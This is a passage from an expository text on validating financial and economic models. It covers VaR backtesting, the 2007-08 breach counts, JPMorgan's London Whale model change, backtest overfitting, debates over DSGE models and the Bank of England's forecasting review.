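If breaches are independent, the formula for the bank's 100 loans also gives the probability of any number of breaches in 250 days. The table uses figures from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, which now calls the yellow zone "amber".

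| True share of days with a breach | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (the model is correct) | 89% | 11% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 3% | 13% | 65% | 22% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19% | 80% |

A correct model leaves the green zone in about 11% of years. A model with a 2% breach rate, twice what it should be, stays green in about 44% of years and reaches the red zone in only 3%. A test's power is its ability to detect a real fault, and this test has low power unless the fault is large. Moving the boundary doesn't help much. If supervisors rejected every model with three or more breaches, they would catch 88% of the models with a 2% breach rate, but they would also reject 46% of the correct ones.

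More data would help. Over five years, a correct model should have 12 or 13 breaches and the faulty one 25. A supervisor who rejected any model with 19 or more would wrongly reject about 5% of correct models and accept about 9% of faulty ones. But over five years banks change their models and holdings, and markets change too, so the count would mix results from several situations.

The harm from a missed fault depends on the size of the losses. If daily results follow a bell curve, a model with a 2% breach rate understates VaR by only 12%, and a capital requirement of three times VaR easily covers that. But large losses are more common in real markets than a bell curve implies, and VaR doesn't measure how far losses go beyond it. Two banks could both have a VaR of $50 million and a perfect breach count, even though one might lose $51 million on each of its worst days and the other $5 billion.

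### Disasters that have not happened yet

The problem is worse for events that happen only once every few decades. Suppose a type of market collapse has a 1 in 50 chance of happening each year, but a bank's model puts the chance at 1 in 1,000. The probability of twenty years without a collapse is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. So there will probably be no collapse in that time to expose the error, even though the model understates the risk by a factor of 20.

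Those twenty quiet years are slight evidence for the model, which gave them a probability of 98%. Someone who first thought the two figures equally likely to be right should now give the model's figure a probability of about 59%. If at least one collapse had happened in that time, the same person should give it only 6%. Even if the other figure is right, the chance of seeing no collapse falls below 5% only after 149 years, which is far longer than a career.

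A bank can therefore check its VaR against a new result every day, much as forecasters check the weather. Most of these results come from ordinary days, so they can show whether the bank has the right figure for a loss that comes a few times a year but provide very little evidence about a loss that could destroy it.

### The breaches of 2007 and 2008

*Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis* (Jorion, 2009) compiles the breach counts of five banks for the period just before the crisis and for its first year.

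| Bank | Breaches expected per year | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 13 | 3 | 10 |
| Bear Stearns | 13 | 0 | 27 |
| JPMorgan Chase | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Credit Suisse | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| UBS | 3 | 0 | 29 |

All 29 of UBS's breaches came in the second half of 2007. The 16 in the third quarter were its first since 1998, according to *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*, a report in the trade magazine Risk. After nearly nine years without a breach, UBS's model went from the green zone to far inside the red zone within three months.

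Historical simulation reacts slowly, which is part of the explanation. Suppose a bank uses 500 days of data, its results follow a bell curve, and price swings suddenly double. Its old VaR is then far too low, and losses exceed it on about 12% of days. After 50 days, only a tenth of the data comes from the new conditions, and the breach rate is still about 8%. After 250 days, the rate is down to 2%. The bank should expect roughly 13 breaches in that first year. The program that averaged all its past observations had the same problem, and the bank's 500-day window limits the error but doesn't prevent it.

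Jorion reports another problem at UBS, whose risk model treated AAA slices of mortgage securities as ordinary AAA corporate bonds. The model used the long, calm price history of those bonds, so the slices looked safe no matter how quickly it took in new data. UBS lost $19 billion on mortgage securities in 2007.

Economists at the Federal Reserve had better data, the daily VaR and trading results of five large American banks. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) found almost no breaches before June 2007. During the crisis, three of the banks had breaches on 2.7% to 4% of days, and the other two on 5% and 10%. The banks' VaR figures rose over months, but the size of their daily gains and losses changed from week to week.

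O'Brien and Szerszen found that, over the whole period, the breach rate was statistically indistinguishable from 1% at four of the five banks. A wrong model can average out this way. For example, four years with no breaches and a fifth with 12 give 12 breaches in 1,250 days, or 0.96%. The fault shows only in the timing. A good model's breaches should be scattered at random, but at all five banks they came in clusters.

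### Too few breaches

The figures from before the crisis were also a warning, because they showed too few breaches. A model that predicts far more breaches than occur is wrong, but the Basel test ignores this kind of error and gives zero breaches a green result. *VaR Exceedances at Large Financial Institutions* (2015), a paper from the risk-software firm Northstar, counted breaches in the banks' public filings. From 2002 to 2006, seven firms reported 12 breaches in total, when their models implied 141. Bear Stearns had none in four years, against an expected 50.

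Some of the excess caution came from how banks compared VaR with their trading results. O'Brien and Szerszen explain that those results included fees and interest, which VaR leaves out, and that this income made losses look smaller. Northstar suggests that banks may also have preferred to overstate VaR a little, because breaches could raise their capital requirement. It quotes a Citigroup filing in which the bank expected "less than two or three" breaches a year, while a correct model would average 2.5.

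O'Brien and Szerszen found that average VaR before the crisis was about twice what the banks' results justified. This overstatement gave the banks a margin of safety, but their losses grew by much more than a factor of two during the crisis. The banks needed a VaR figure that changed with the markets, and years of green test results had not shown whether theirs would.

O'Brien and Szerszen got better results on this point by applying a simple statistical formula, which gives recent days the most weight, to each bank's past trading results. There were still too many breaches in the crisis, but they were fewer than with the banks' own models and didn't cluster. The formula has an important drawback for a bank: it uses only total gains and losses, so managers can't use it to identify which holdings are dangerous. Its risk estimates also rose too much after single days with very large losses.

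Northstar counted 34 breaches at Credit Suisse during the crisis years of 2007 and 2008, against an expected five, and 23 at Goldman Sachs, against an expected 25. In December 2006, Goldman's mortgage desk had lost more than its VaR several days in a row, and Jorion describes how the bank investigated and then cut its exposure. Those losses would have meant little to a supervisor counting breaches across the whole bank over a year.

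Lehman Brothers had only four breaches in 2007, though its model implied 13, and it went bankrupt in September 2008. Risk magazine's *Exceptions to the rule* concludes that breaches cannot predict which banks will fail. The number of breaches doesn't measure how much risk a bank is taking. As Northstar points out, a bank that doubles all its positions doubles both its VaR and its losses, so its breach count stays the same.

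### The London Whale

In these cases the banks' models gave too little warning, but in early 2012 JPMorgan Chase replaced a model that did give a warning. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations described the episode in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its spare deposits, had built up huge positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that companies default. Other traders called the man who placed the trades in London "the London Whale".

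In January 2012 the office's VaR rose so high that it pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit. The bank temporarily raised the limit rather than reduce the positions, and at the end of the month it approved a new VaR model for the office. Reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, with no matching change in what the office owned. This ended the breach and gave the traders room to take more risk. The face value of the portfolio's contracts grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first quarter.

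Staff had been working on the new model since 2011 and believed the old one exaggerated the risk, so escaping the limit was not the bank's only reason for developing it. But the subcommittee found that the office pressed for quick approval because the new model would end the breach. Banks have less reason to hurry to replace a model whose risk figures are too low.

The new model also contained mistakes. It ran on spreadsheets, and staff copied data between them by hand. JPMorgan's own investigation found that one formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet would give 10/210, or 4.8%, instead of 10/105, or 9.5%. The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the formula halved every such change. Careful verification would have caught this error, which made prices look half as volatile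 as they were.

On 10 May the bank went back to the old model and corrected its published VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. It eventually lost at least $6.2 billion. A risk limit can't restrain traders who can change how the bank measures risk, but the bad trades caused the loss, not the spreadsheet, and VaR was not the only ignored warning. The office broke its various risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of the year.

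### What regulators changed

The Basel Committee's newer market-risk rules replace VaR with expected shortfall when banks calculate their capital. Under these rules, expected shortfall is the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days. It would be much higher for the bank that loses $5 billion on its worst days than for the one that loses $51 million. Banks must also calculate it for a period of severe market stress, so the crisis stays in the data even after a few calm years.

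Expected shortfall is harder to estimate and test because it depends on the size of the rarest losses. With 500 days of data, the worst 2.5% is only 12 or 13 days, and one of them can greatly change their average loss. O'Brien and Szerszen's own estimates of expected shortfall were fairly accurate before the crisis but too low during it. Supervisors still backtest by counting breaches of a one-day VaR, with the same zones as in 1996.

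The new rules also test each trading desk separately, which could reveal a problem, like UBS's mortgage holdings, that is hidden in the bank's total. A desk can lose permission to use its own model if it has more than 12 breaches in a year. This limit is generous, since by the Basel Committee's figures a model with five times as many breaches as it should have would stay within it about 52% of the time. A second test compares the gains and losses in the risk model with those calculated from the prices the traders use, and it can find faults even when the desk has had no large losses.

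The committee's revised rules date from 1 January 2023, according to the regulatory database Better Regulation, but they apply to banks only where national authorities adopt them. In 2025 the European Union postponed its version to January 2027, and the Bank of England proposed delaying the part on banks' own models until January 2028. VaR breaches still mattered in the United States in 2025. After new tariffs unsettled markets that April, American banks had more breaches than in any quarter since 2021. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty* reports that the Federal Reserve made JPMorgan hold billions of dollars more in capital.

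Banks' models seem to have become too cautious again after the crisis. O'Brien and Szerszeń found this in the Federal Reserve's data in *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (2017). Northstar counted 30 breaches at six firms from 2009 to 2014, when the models implied there would be about 264. We can't judge from those counts how the models would do in another crisis, just as we couldn't from the 2006 counts.

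### The best of a hundred worthless strategies

A bank that tests its VaR model has one model and too few bad days. People who design trading strategies often have the opposite problem, because they can test thousands of strategies on the same few years of prices. They simulate how each rule, such as "buy shares that have risen for three months", would have performed, and keep the best. (Traders call this a backtest too.)

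Investors usually compare strategies by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average yearly return above what a safe investment pays, divided by the volatility of the returns. The American stock market's long-run ratio is about 0.4. A strategy that returns 10% above the safe rate with 10% volatility has a ratio of 1, which most investors would be very happy with.

Now suppose that a researcher tests 100 strategies on five years of prices, and all of them are worthless, with a true ratio of zero. Luck will make some look good and others bad. The measured ratio of a worthless strategy over T years has a typical error of about 1/√T, which is 0.45 for five years. The largest of 100 independent draws from a standard bell curve is on average 2.5, so

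expected best Sharpe ratio ≈ 2.5 × 0.45 ≈ 1.1

The table gives the expected best result for other numbers of worthless strategies.

| Strategies tried | Best ratio, 5 years of data | Best ratio, 20 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 1.7 | 0.9 |

If the researcher had tried only one strategy, a ratio of 1.1 would be impressive, since a worthless strategy does that well less than 1% of the time. After 100 attempts, we should expect the best one to do that well by luck alone. An investor who sees only the winning backtest can't tell whether the researcher tried one strategy or 100.

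In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014), David Bailey, Jonathan Borwein and colleagues calculated that with five years of data, a researcher who tries more than about 45 independent versions of a strategy should expect at least one to have a Sharpe ratio of 1 in the backtest, even if all of them are worthless. They call this problem backtest overfitting. A rule with three settings and four possible values for each already has 64 versions, although similar versions produce similar results and so count as fewer independent attempts.

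The economist's house-price equation fitted the past because the data were consistent with three explanations. A wrong financial model can fit the past because it was chosen in a search for models that fit, even if the code and the statistics of each test contain no mistakes.

The obvious remedy is holdout data, which is history that the researcher sets aside and uses only to test the winner. On a fresh five years, the best of the 100 worthless strategies has an expected ratio of zero. But this works only once, because if the winner fails and the researcher tests the second-best, and then the third, the holdout becomes part of the search. If each worthless strategy has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 64%. Researchers also know some of the history they set aside. Anyone who designs a strategy today knows that bank shares collapsed in 2008 and can hardly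 avoid using that knowledge.

Another remedy is to require a better result when more strategies have been tried. A researcher with five years of data should require a ratio of about 1.5 to keep the chance of a false discovery among 100 strategies below 5%. But a worthwhile strategy with a true ratio of 0.5 has less than a 2% chance of reaching that. Supervisors face the same trade-off with VaR models, because a stricter test rejects more of the good ones. The count of strategies also has to be complete, and it is hard to include those that other people tried on the same prices and never mentioned.

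### What happens to published patterns

The best test of a pattern in past prices is whether it continues in the years after somebody finds it. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), R. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff ran this test on 97 company characteristics that published studies had linked to higher or lower share returns. They compared three periods: the years that the original study used, the years between the end of its data and publication, and the years after publication.

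Average returns from the patterns were 26% lower between the end of the original data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. A pattern that earned 1% a month in the original data would on average have earned 0.74% a month before publication and 0.42% afterwards.

Few investors had heard of the patterns in the second period, so McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as an upper limit on how much of the original return came from searching through the data. If the patterns had all been like the 100 worthless strategies, the returns would have disappeared. The further fall after publication suggests that investors read the studies and traded on them, which pushed prices towards the level at which the patterns no longer paid. This would also explain why the returns fell less among shares that are costly or risky to trade.

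These patterns had survived peer review, and a strategy a salesman has picked from thousands of private backtests will probably do worse. But even an investor who finds a real pattern and tests it properly on data nobody has searched may earn much less than the test showed, because other people are looking at the same prices.

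## Why do macroeconomic models outlive failed forecasts?

A bank can compare its value-at-risk model with a new result every trading day. Economists who model a whole country get only four new figures for national output a year, or 80 in twenty years, and few of those come from a crisis. The models central banks used before 2008 gave no warning of the crash, but central banks revised them and kept using them. *Bayesian Estimation of DSGE Models* (Guerrón-Quintana and Nason, 2025) reports continuing interest in them among academics and policymakers.

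### One household and its expectations

These are dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models. "Dynamic" means that people in the model plan ahead, "stochastic" that random shocks hit them, and "general equilibrium" that everyone's decisions have to fit together.

In his notes *Dynamic Stochastic General Equilibrium Models in Macroeconomics (DSGEs)* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi describes the earliest DSGE models in terms he admits are hostile. In these models, the whole economy is one immortal person who owns everything, likes consuming, dislikes working and knows the odds of every future shock. A recession happens when a shock makes this person's technology worse and the best plan is to work less until it recovers.

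Later versions, called New Keynesian models, add a central bank and firms that can change their prices only now and then. When the central bank cuts its interest rate in these models, prices are slow to move, so borrowing becomes cheaper even after allowing for inflation, and households spend sooner. Firms hire more workers to meet the demand, wages and costs go up, and inflation rises a little.

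The hard part to compute is expectations. What people do today depends on what they expect, which depends on what everyone will do later. A typical equation for inflation is

inflation this quarter = 0.99 × expected inflation next quarter + 0.1 × output gap

The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level. Suppose it is 1% today and everybody knows that it will halve each quarter. Each quarter's inflation depends partly on the next quarter's, and adding up the effects over all future quarters gives 0.2 percentage points of inflation today. If the gap shrinks by only a tenth each quarter, the total is 0.9 points. Today's gap is the same in both cases, but people raise prices more when they know it will last longer. A full model has many such equations, and the computer solves for behaviour that makes everyone's expectations right on average, so the people in the model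 understand their economy as well as the model's builders do.

The standard example is the model that Frank Smets of the European Central Bank and Raf Wouters of the National Bank of Belgium published in 2007. They first developed it for the euro area and then fitted it to American data. Whelan (2016), in *The Smets-Wouters Model*, counts the papers on both versions among the most cited in economics in recent years. The American version uses seven series (output, consumption, investment, hours worked, wages, inflation and the central bank's interest rate) and has seven kinds of shock.

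| How Smets and Wouters settled it | Examples |
|---|---|
| Assumed | Households behave like a single planner; firms and workers can reset prices and wages only at random times; expectations agree with the model |
| Fixed in advance (5 numbers) | Capital wears out at 2.5% a quarter; spending from outside the model, mainly by government, is 18% of output |
| Estimated from the data (36 numbers) | How often firms reset prices; how strongly the central bank reacts to inflation; how large each shock usually is |

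Economists usually call the second row calibration and the third estimation. The estimation is Bayesian, meaning researchers start with a range of values they find plausible and adjust it using the data. Christiano, Eichenbaum and Trabandt (2018), in *On DSGE Models*, explain why this helps. If a model could match the data only when firms changed prices every two years, records of actual prices would contradict that value, and the starting range would count heavily against it. In their own estimate of a closely related model, firms change prices every 2.3 quarters on average and wages change about once a year.

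Economists added some of the assumptions because the model fitted badly without them. In the data, consumption rises gradually after a rate cut and then falls back, but households in a basic model raise it at once. In 2005, Christiano, Eichenbaum and Evans therefore assumed that people form habits and dislike sudden changes in consumption. They also assumed that changing investment quickly is costly. There is independent evidence for both assumptions, but economists can no longer use the gradual rise to test the model, because the assumptions were chosen to produce it.

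### Three poor forecasters

In early comparisons, DSGE models forecast about as well as purely statistical models and central banks' official forecasts, and sometimes better. *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?* (Edge and Gürkaynak, 2010) compared a standard DSGE model with the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts and with a statistical model that predicts each series from the recent values of all of them, without any theory of households or firms. The DSGE model's errors were similar to those of the other two and often smaller, but all three had almost no ability to forecast inflation or growth.

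Edge and Gürkaynak point out that economists had taken the earlier forecasting successes of dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models as evidence that the models captured how the economy moves. Matching the accuracy of other methods is much weaker evidence, because those methods can hardly forecast at all.

There is a good excuse for failed forecasts. A central bank that does its job well removes the part of inflation that anyone could have predicted. Suppose that a known pressure typically moves inflation up or down by 1 percentage point, and that unforeseeable surprises typically add 0.5 points. One forecaster has a perfect model of the pressure and of the bank's response, while another always forecasts the average.

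| | Typical error, perfect model | Typical error, always forecasting the average |
|---|---|---|
| The bank does nothing | 0.50 | 1.12 |
| The bank offsets 90% of the pressure | 0.50 | 0.51 |

When the central bank does nothing, a forecaster with a perfect model easily outperforms one with no model. When the bank offsets most of the pressure, their records would look the same for decades. A poor record in calm, well-managed years therefore doesn't show whether a model is right or wrong.

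Shalizi accepts that there is little to predict in an economy under control, but asks why anyone should then believe what the model implies about untried policies. He would be impressed by a model that beat simple rivals when the economy was out of control, and notes that Edge and Gürkaynak do not show that the model did this.

The years after 2008 were closer to that test. The Federal Reserve's interest rate reached zero in December 2008, so the Fed could no longer fight the recession by cutting rates. Christiano and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Michael Cai and others, published by the New York Fed, that examined forecasts made at the time with the bank's own DSGE model. The model's forecasts of growth and inflation were about as accurate as those of private forecasters, and it predicted the slow recovery better than the median forecast of the Fed's policymakers. This is evidence for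 the model, though it comes from only one recovery.

### Romer's charge and the reply

"The Trouble with Macroeconomics" (2016), by Paul Romer, who was about to become the World Bank's chief economist, is the best-known attack on the field. Romer complained that macroeconomists explain recessions by imaginary shocks that no person causes, and compared one of these shocks to phlogiston, the substance chemists once believed burning things gave off. He also thought that modellers' assumptions often decide their results. He believed economists let this continue because they had come to put loyalty to admired leaders of the field above the facts.

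The tone of the models' defenders did not help. In his talk *Your model is beautiful, but does it predict?*, the statistician Daniel McDonald quotes a 2017 draft of *On DSGE Models* in which Christiano and his co-authors called people who don't like DSGE models "dilettantes". They left that out of the 2018 version, which mainly reviews how the models developed and how central banks use them, and briefly replies to another critic, Joseph Stiglitz.

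Defenders of these models point out that nobody can run a controlled trial on a national economy, so a central bank that wants to know what a new policy would do has to use some model. If the model isn't explicit, the bank must weigh the competing effects informally, and outsiders can't inspect its judgment. Before each Fed policy meeting, for example, staff simulate, partly with DSGE models, what would happen if oil became cheaper or the dollar rose. These simulations can be useful even if nobody knows whether the dollar will rise.

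Christiano and colleagues admit that the models missed the growing danger of a financial crisis. Until 2008, postwar recessions in the United States and Western Europe hadn't seemed closely tied to financial trouble, and modellers who had tried adding financial effects found that they made little difference. Like the mortgage data, the postwar record contained no comparable crisis.

Modellers have since added bank runs to macroeconomic models. In a model by Mark Gertler and Nobuhiro Kiyotaki, lightly regulated "shadow banks" use short-term loans to buy long-term assets. Suppose their assets are worth 120 and they owe 100. If every lender refused to renew at once, the banks would have to sell quickly at low prices, but the sale would still cover their debts, so lenders have no reason to panic. If a fall in house prices then reduces the assets to 110, the banks are still solvent, but a quick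 sale would raise only 95. Each lender now has a reason to refuse if the others do, so a small loss has made a collapse possible.

Christiano and colleagues hope that such models can one day estimate the probability of a crisis. Crises are too rare to estimate this by counting them, but a model can also use data from calm years. The estimate would then depend heavily on the model's assumptions, including that people already know the probability of a crisis. Christiano and colleagues call this assumption implausible and describe the models as still in their infancy. They also doubt that the next generation of models will predict the timing of the next crisis.

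Finally, they argue that DSGE models pass "the market test" because so many central banks use them. This is the weakest part of their defence. Banks kept using the Gaussian copula for years after their own specialists had found its fault, partly because everyone else used it.

### What could count against a policy model?

Suppose a model forecasts growth of 2% if the central bank cuts its rate and 1.5% if it doesn't. The bank cuts, a war raises the price of oil, and output falls by 1%. The forecast was wrong by three percentage points, but the cut may still have added half a point, as the model predicted. Economists can't check this directly because they can't observe the same year without the cut.

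McDonald replies that a correct model of causes must also predict accurately, so a model that predicts badly has the causes wrong. This argument doesn't always hold, because the perfect model of inflation in the table above predicts no better than a constant when policy works well. But a correct model should predict better than its rivals when there is something to predict, and defenders can't excuse failure in those cases by saying that the model is only for comparing policies.

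More direct evidence about policy comes from changes in interest rates that were not a response to the state of the economy. Economists can identify these, for instance, by measuring how markets move in the minutes around a central bank's announcement. In the earliest DSGE models, such a change has no effect on output. Christiano and colleagues estimated the effect in 700 ways, varying the starting date and a technical setting, and output generally rose after a rate cut. Evidence like this, together with data on households and jobs, ended the early enthusiasm for those models.

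In the standard New Keynesian model, a single household represents all consumers, and a rate cut works mainly by leading it to spend now instead of later. Data on actual households show that this effect is weak, partly because many of them cannot borrow. The model also implied that a promise to keep rates low would stimulate the economy far more than economists found believable. In response, newer models include many different households, some of them unable to borrow, and so explain the effects of rate cuts and such promises differently.

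Some observations have counted against policy models, but modellers have usually responded by replacing a part and keeping the approach. Christiano and colleagues write that there is "simply no credible alternative" to it, which makes it hard to see what result would persuade them to give it up. A fairer test would be for modellers to publish the expected effect of a policy before a government adopts it. Some of their predictions are definite enough to test this way. In standard models, an extra $1 of government spending normally raises output by less than $1, but in one well-known version it raises output by much more than $1 when interest rates are stuck at zero.

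### A straitjacket that doesn't fit

Researchers often judge these models by a single number, the marginal data density, which measures how probable the model makes the observed data. Pagan and Wickens (2019), in *Checking if the straitjacket fits*, object that this number was designed for comparing models. It can't show that all of them are bad. If one model gives the data a probability of one in a billion and another gives one in a trillion, the first scores a thousand times higher, though both may be very poor models.

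They prefer to simulate a model and check whether the simulated economy looks like the real one. They tried this on a well-known 2014 model by Christiano, Roberto Motto and Massimo Rostagno, who had concluded that changes in the riskiness of firms cause most of the fluctuations in the American economy. The table gives the standard deviation of each series, in per cent.

| | Real data | Full model | Model without risk shocks |
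|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.7 | 1.22 | 0.84 |
| Consumption | 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Investment | 2.1 | 3.80 | 2.07 |
| Credit | 1.2 | 2.04 | 1.09 |

The simulated economy is far too volatile, and its output per person shrinks three times as often as it did in reality. Removing the risk shocks brings the model much closer to the data, which casts doubt on the claim that they drive the economy. Yet the New York Fed model that predicted the slow recovery is a variant of this one. A model can evidently be useful for one purpose and fail badly at another, as when the European weather model predicted the paths of hurricanes well but their strength badly.

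Pagan and Wickens also tested a smaller model by Peter Ireland. People in such a model use all the information they have, so nobody should be able to predict their mistakes from that information. But current growth and inflation helped to predict their mistakes about next quarter's growth. This is the same warning sign as when observations keep coming in above a weather model's forecast. The Smets and Wouters model has failed a related test by David Meenagh and colleagues, who checked whether its variables move together as they do in real data.

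In a 2011 critique, Hashem Pesaran and Ron Smith used the word "straitjacket" for theory that restricts a model too tightly. Pagan and Wickens borrow the word but would still keep the theory, which requires researchers to explain, among other things, why some changes in an economy are permanent. They only want economists to check whether the theory fits the data.

### Thousands of households instead of one

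Agent-based models leave out the planner and simulate thousands of separate households, firms and banks that follow simple rules. None of them needs to know how the economy works, and one firm's bankruptcy can cause others to fail without an outside shock.

The builders of an agent-based model must choose each rule of behavior directly, such as how much a worried household saves or when a bank stops lending. In a DSGE model, the builders specify what people want and what they can afford, then derive their behavior mathematically. Ten rules with three reasonable settings each give 59,049 versions of an agent-based model, while fifty years of quarterly data contain only 200 observations of each series, so many versions will fit the same history. Household surveys and company accounts can rule out some of them. Christiano and colleagues hope to use the same kind of evidence to choose between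 DSGE models that fit the national figures equally well.

In 2023 Sebastian Poledna and colleagues published an agent-based model of Austria that could compete with standard statistical and DSGE models in out-of-sample forecasts. Given Edge and Gürkaynak's results, that is a modest achievement, but it gives economists a testable rival to DSGE models.

### The critics' own bugs

In the autumn of 2022, McDonald and Shalizi released a paper that seemed to seriously damage the Smets and Wouters model. They first simulated data from the model with known parameter values and tried to recover those values, much as Carter had done with his invented oil field. They then swapped the labels on real data, so that the program might receive hours worked as inflation and investment as hours worked. If the variables in a model mean something, swapping them should make the model fit much worse. Shalizi (2022),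 in *Your Favorite DSGE Sucks*, compares the swap to labeling hares as the predators and lynxes as the prey in a predator-prey model.

The paper reported that the model failed both tests. Even with centuries of simulated data, the program could not recover many of the values, and the model often fitted the mislabelled data better than the real data. The economics blog Marginal Revolution publicised the paper in a post called *A Big and Embarrassing Challenge to DSGE Models* (2022).

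In a forum thread about the paper *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective*, users of Dynare, a program for solving DSGE models, were suspicious and said that recovering parameters from simulated data normally works.

McDonald had made the code public, and the economist Josh Brault went through it. The Japanese blog himaginary reproduces his findings. The program drew random shocks of the correct typical size and then multiplied them by that size again, so shocks with a typical size of 0.2 entered the simulated economy at 0.04. This helped explain one of the paper's odd results, that the estimated shock sizes were roughly the squares of the true ones. On that point, the estimates were correct for the faulty data. Brault also found a typing error that gave two unrelated parameters the same value.

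His check, which any modeller can use, was to put the same parameter values into the critics' program and into Dynare. Output growth varied far less in the critics' program. McDonald thanked him, and in December 2022 Shalizi added a notice to his post saying that bugs affected all the paper's numerical results and that the authors would have to fix the code and rerun everything. He still expected the general pattern to hold, because an older DSGE model had behaved similarly in other software, but he accepted that readers might now trust that expectation less.

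The corrected results had not appeared by July 2026, when Shalizi's *Research* page still listed only the 2022 preprint. The original numbers are therefore not evidence against the Smets and Wouters model, though both tests are still good ideas. The critics had made a verification error, which an outsider found within weeks because he could read their code.

### The Bank of England looks at its mistakes

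British inflation rose above 11% in 2022, which the Bank of England had not predicted. Reuters' *Bank of England forecasts in the dock as Bernanke verdict looms* describes how the Bank's chief economist had to explain why its models had failed. Some other European countries had higher inflation, and their central banks made larger errors. The Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting.

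Accuracy alone had never decided which models the Bank kept. *To change or not to change* (Goutsmedt, Sergi and colleagues, 2023) uses archives and interviews to study the Bank's forecasting models from 1974 to 2014. It attributes decisions to keep or replace a model to the modellers, the institution and material conditions. Central banks also have to explain their decisions to the public, and *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) notes that forecasters often keep their models simple for this reason. It adds that a more complicated model can forecast worse because it has more parameters to estimate.

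Bernanke reported in April 2024. According to the Economics Observatory, a British website on economic policy, he found "important, worrying and often surprising failings". His 12 recommendations covered software and data handling as well as economics. He advised the Bank to replace or at least thoroughly overhaul its main DSGE model, COMPASS, and to publish alternative scenarios beside its main forecast. He also wanted its staff to examine regularly which models, or parts of models, had contributed to forecast errors.

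The Bank of England published two such scenarios in May 2025, one with weaker demand and one with more persistent inflation. In January 2026 it began to publish a record of its forecast errors. The *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) tests whether past forecasts were accurate, whether they were wrong in the same direction too often, and whether the Bank made good use of the information available at the time. The Bank plans to repeat the evaluation in future years and has invited outside experts to comment on it.

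## What happens when decisions based on a model change the evidence?

The Bank of England can compare its old forecasts with what happened later, but what happened depended partly on the interest rates it set after reading those forecasts. When people act on a model, their actions help produce the data they later test it against, so a wrong model can fit the data perfectly.

A hypothetical firm sells one product and has no costs. At a price of p pounds it sells 12 − 2p units a week, but its managers believe it sells A − p, where A is a number they must estimate. In their model, each extra pound on the price reduces weekly sales by one unit, when it really reduces them by two. This is a structural error, because changing A does not change the slope.

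Each week the managers charge A/2, the price that looks most profitable in their model. Then they adjust A until the model matches that week's sales. The table starts with A = 10.

| Week | Price | Predicted sales | Actual sales | Profit | New value of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 2.00 | 10.00 | 7.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 5.00 | 17.50 | 8.50 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 3.50 | 14.88 | 7.75 |
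| 4 | 3.88 | 3.88 | 4.25 | 16.47 | 8.13 |
| Eventually | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 16.00 | 8.00 |

The gap between predicted and actual sales halves every week, and the firm settles at A = 8 and a price of 4. It predicts sales of 4 and sells 4. A price of 3 would sell 6 units and earn 18, but the model predicts only 5 sales and a profit of 15, so the managers see no reason to try it. If they did, they would sell one more unit than predicted and discover the error.

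The first few weeks did contain the evidence the managers needed. When the price fell from 5 to 3.50, sales rose by three, or two for each pound of the cut. The managers could have found the right slope by fitting their model to all the weeks, but they used only the latest one. Once the price stops moving, every new week repeats the same observation. The economist with ten years of house prices had a similar problem, because income and credit had always grown together. Unlike her historical data, the managers' data came from their own decisions.

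### Beliefs that nobody tests

Game theorists call this situation a self-confirming equilibrium. Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, define it as one in which everyone does what is best given their beliefs, and everyone's beliefs are correct about what actually happens. Beliefs about anything else can be wrong. The managers are right about a price of 4 and wrong about every other price.

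Laboratory experiments suggest that such mistakes are expensive. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Players who refuse a low offer knowingly give up money. But Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, report that proposers lost three to five times as much as those players did, by making offers that were not the most profitable. The proposers couldn't have known that a different offer would have earned them more, because they never saw how people would have answered it.

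The same paper gives a reason to doubt that many real firms are stuck like the one in the example. The economist Frank Hahn had suggested in the 1970s that firms leave their prices alone because they wrongly expect any change to reduce profits. Fudenberg and Levine reply that inflation and rivals' pricing constantly change how a firm's price compares with other prices, so the firm gets plenty of feedback. In the example, cutting the price to 3.90 raises earnings to 16.38, and managers who noticed the improvement could keep cutting until they reached 3.

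False beliefs should last longer where trials are rare and their results arrive slowly. Fudenberg and Levine discuss a model of taxation by Alberto Alesina and George-Marios Angeletos in which voters think that income depends mostly on luck, so they vote for high taxes on the rich. These taxes discourage investment, and when there is little investment, income does depend mostly on luck. A small tax cut would produce some evidence against the voters' belief, but its effect on output might take years to appear and would be hard to separate from the effects of other events.

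### The least wrong model

The managers' model fits exactly at a price of 4, but often none of the versions that people consider fits exactly. Bayes' rule moves probability towards the versions that make the observed data more likely. In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk showed that when every version is false, someone who learns by this rule becomes almost certain, with enough data, of the version closest to the truth.

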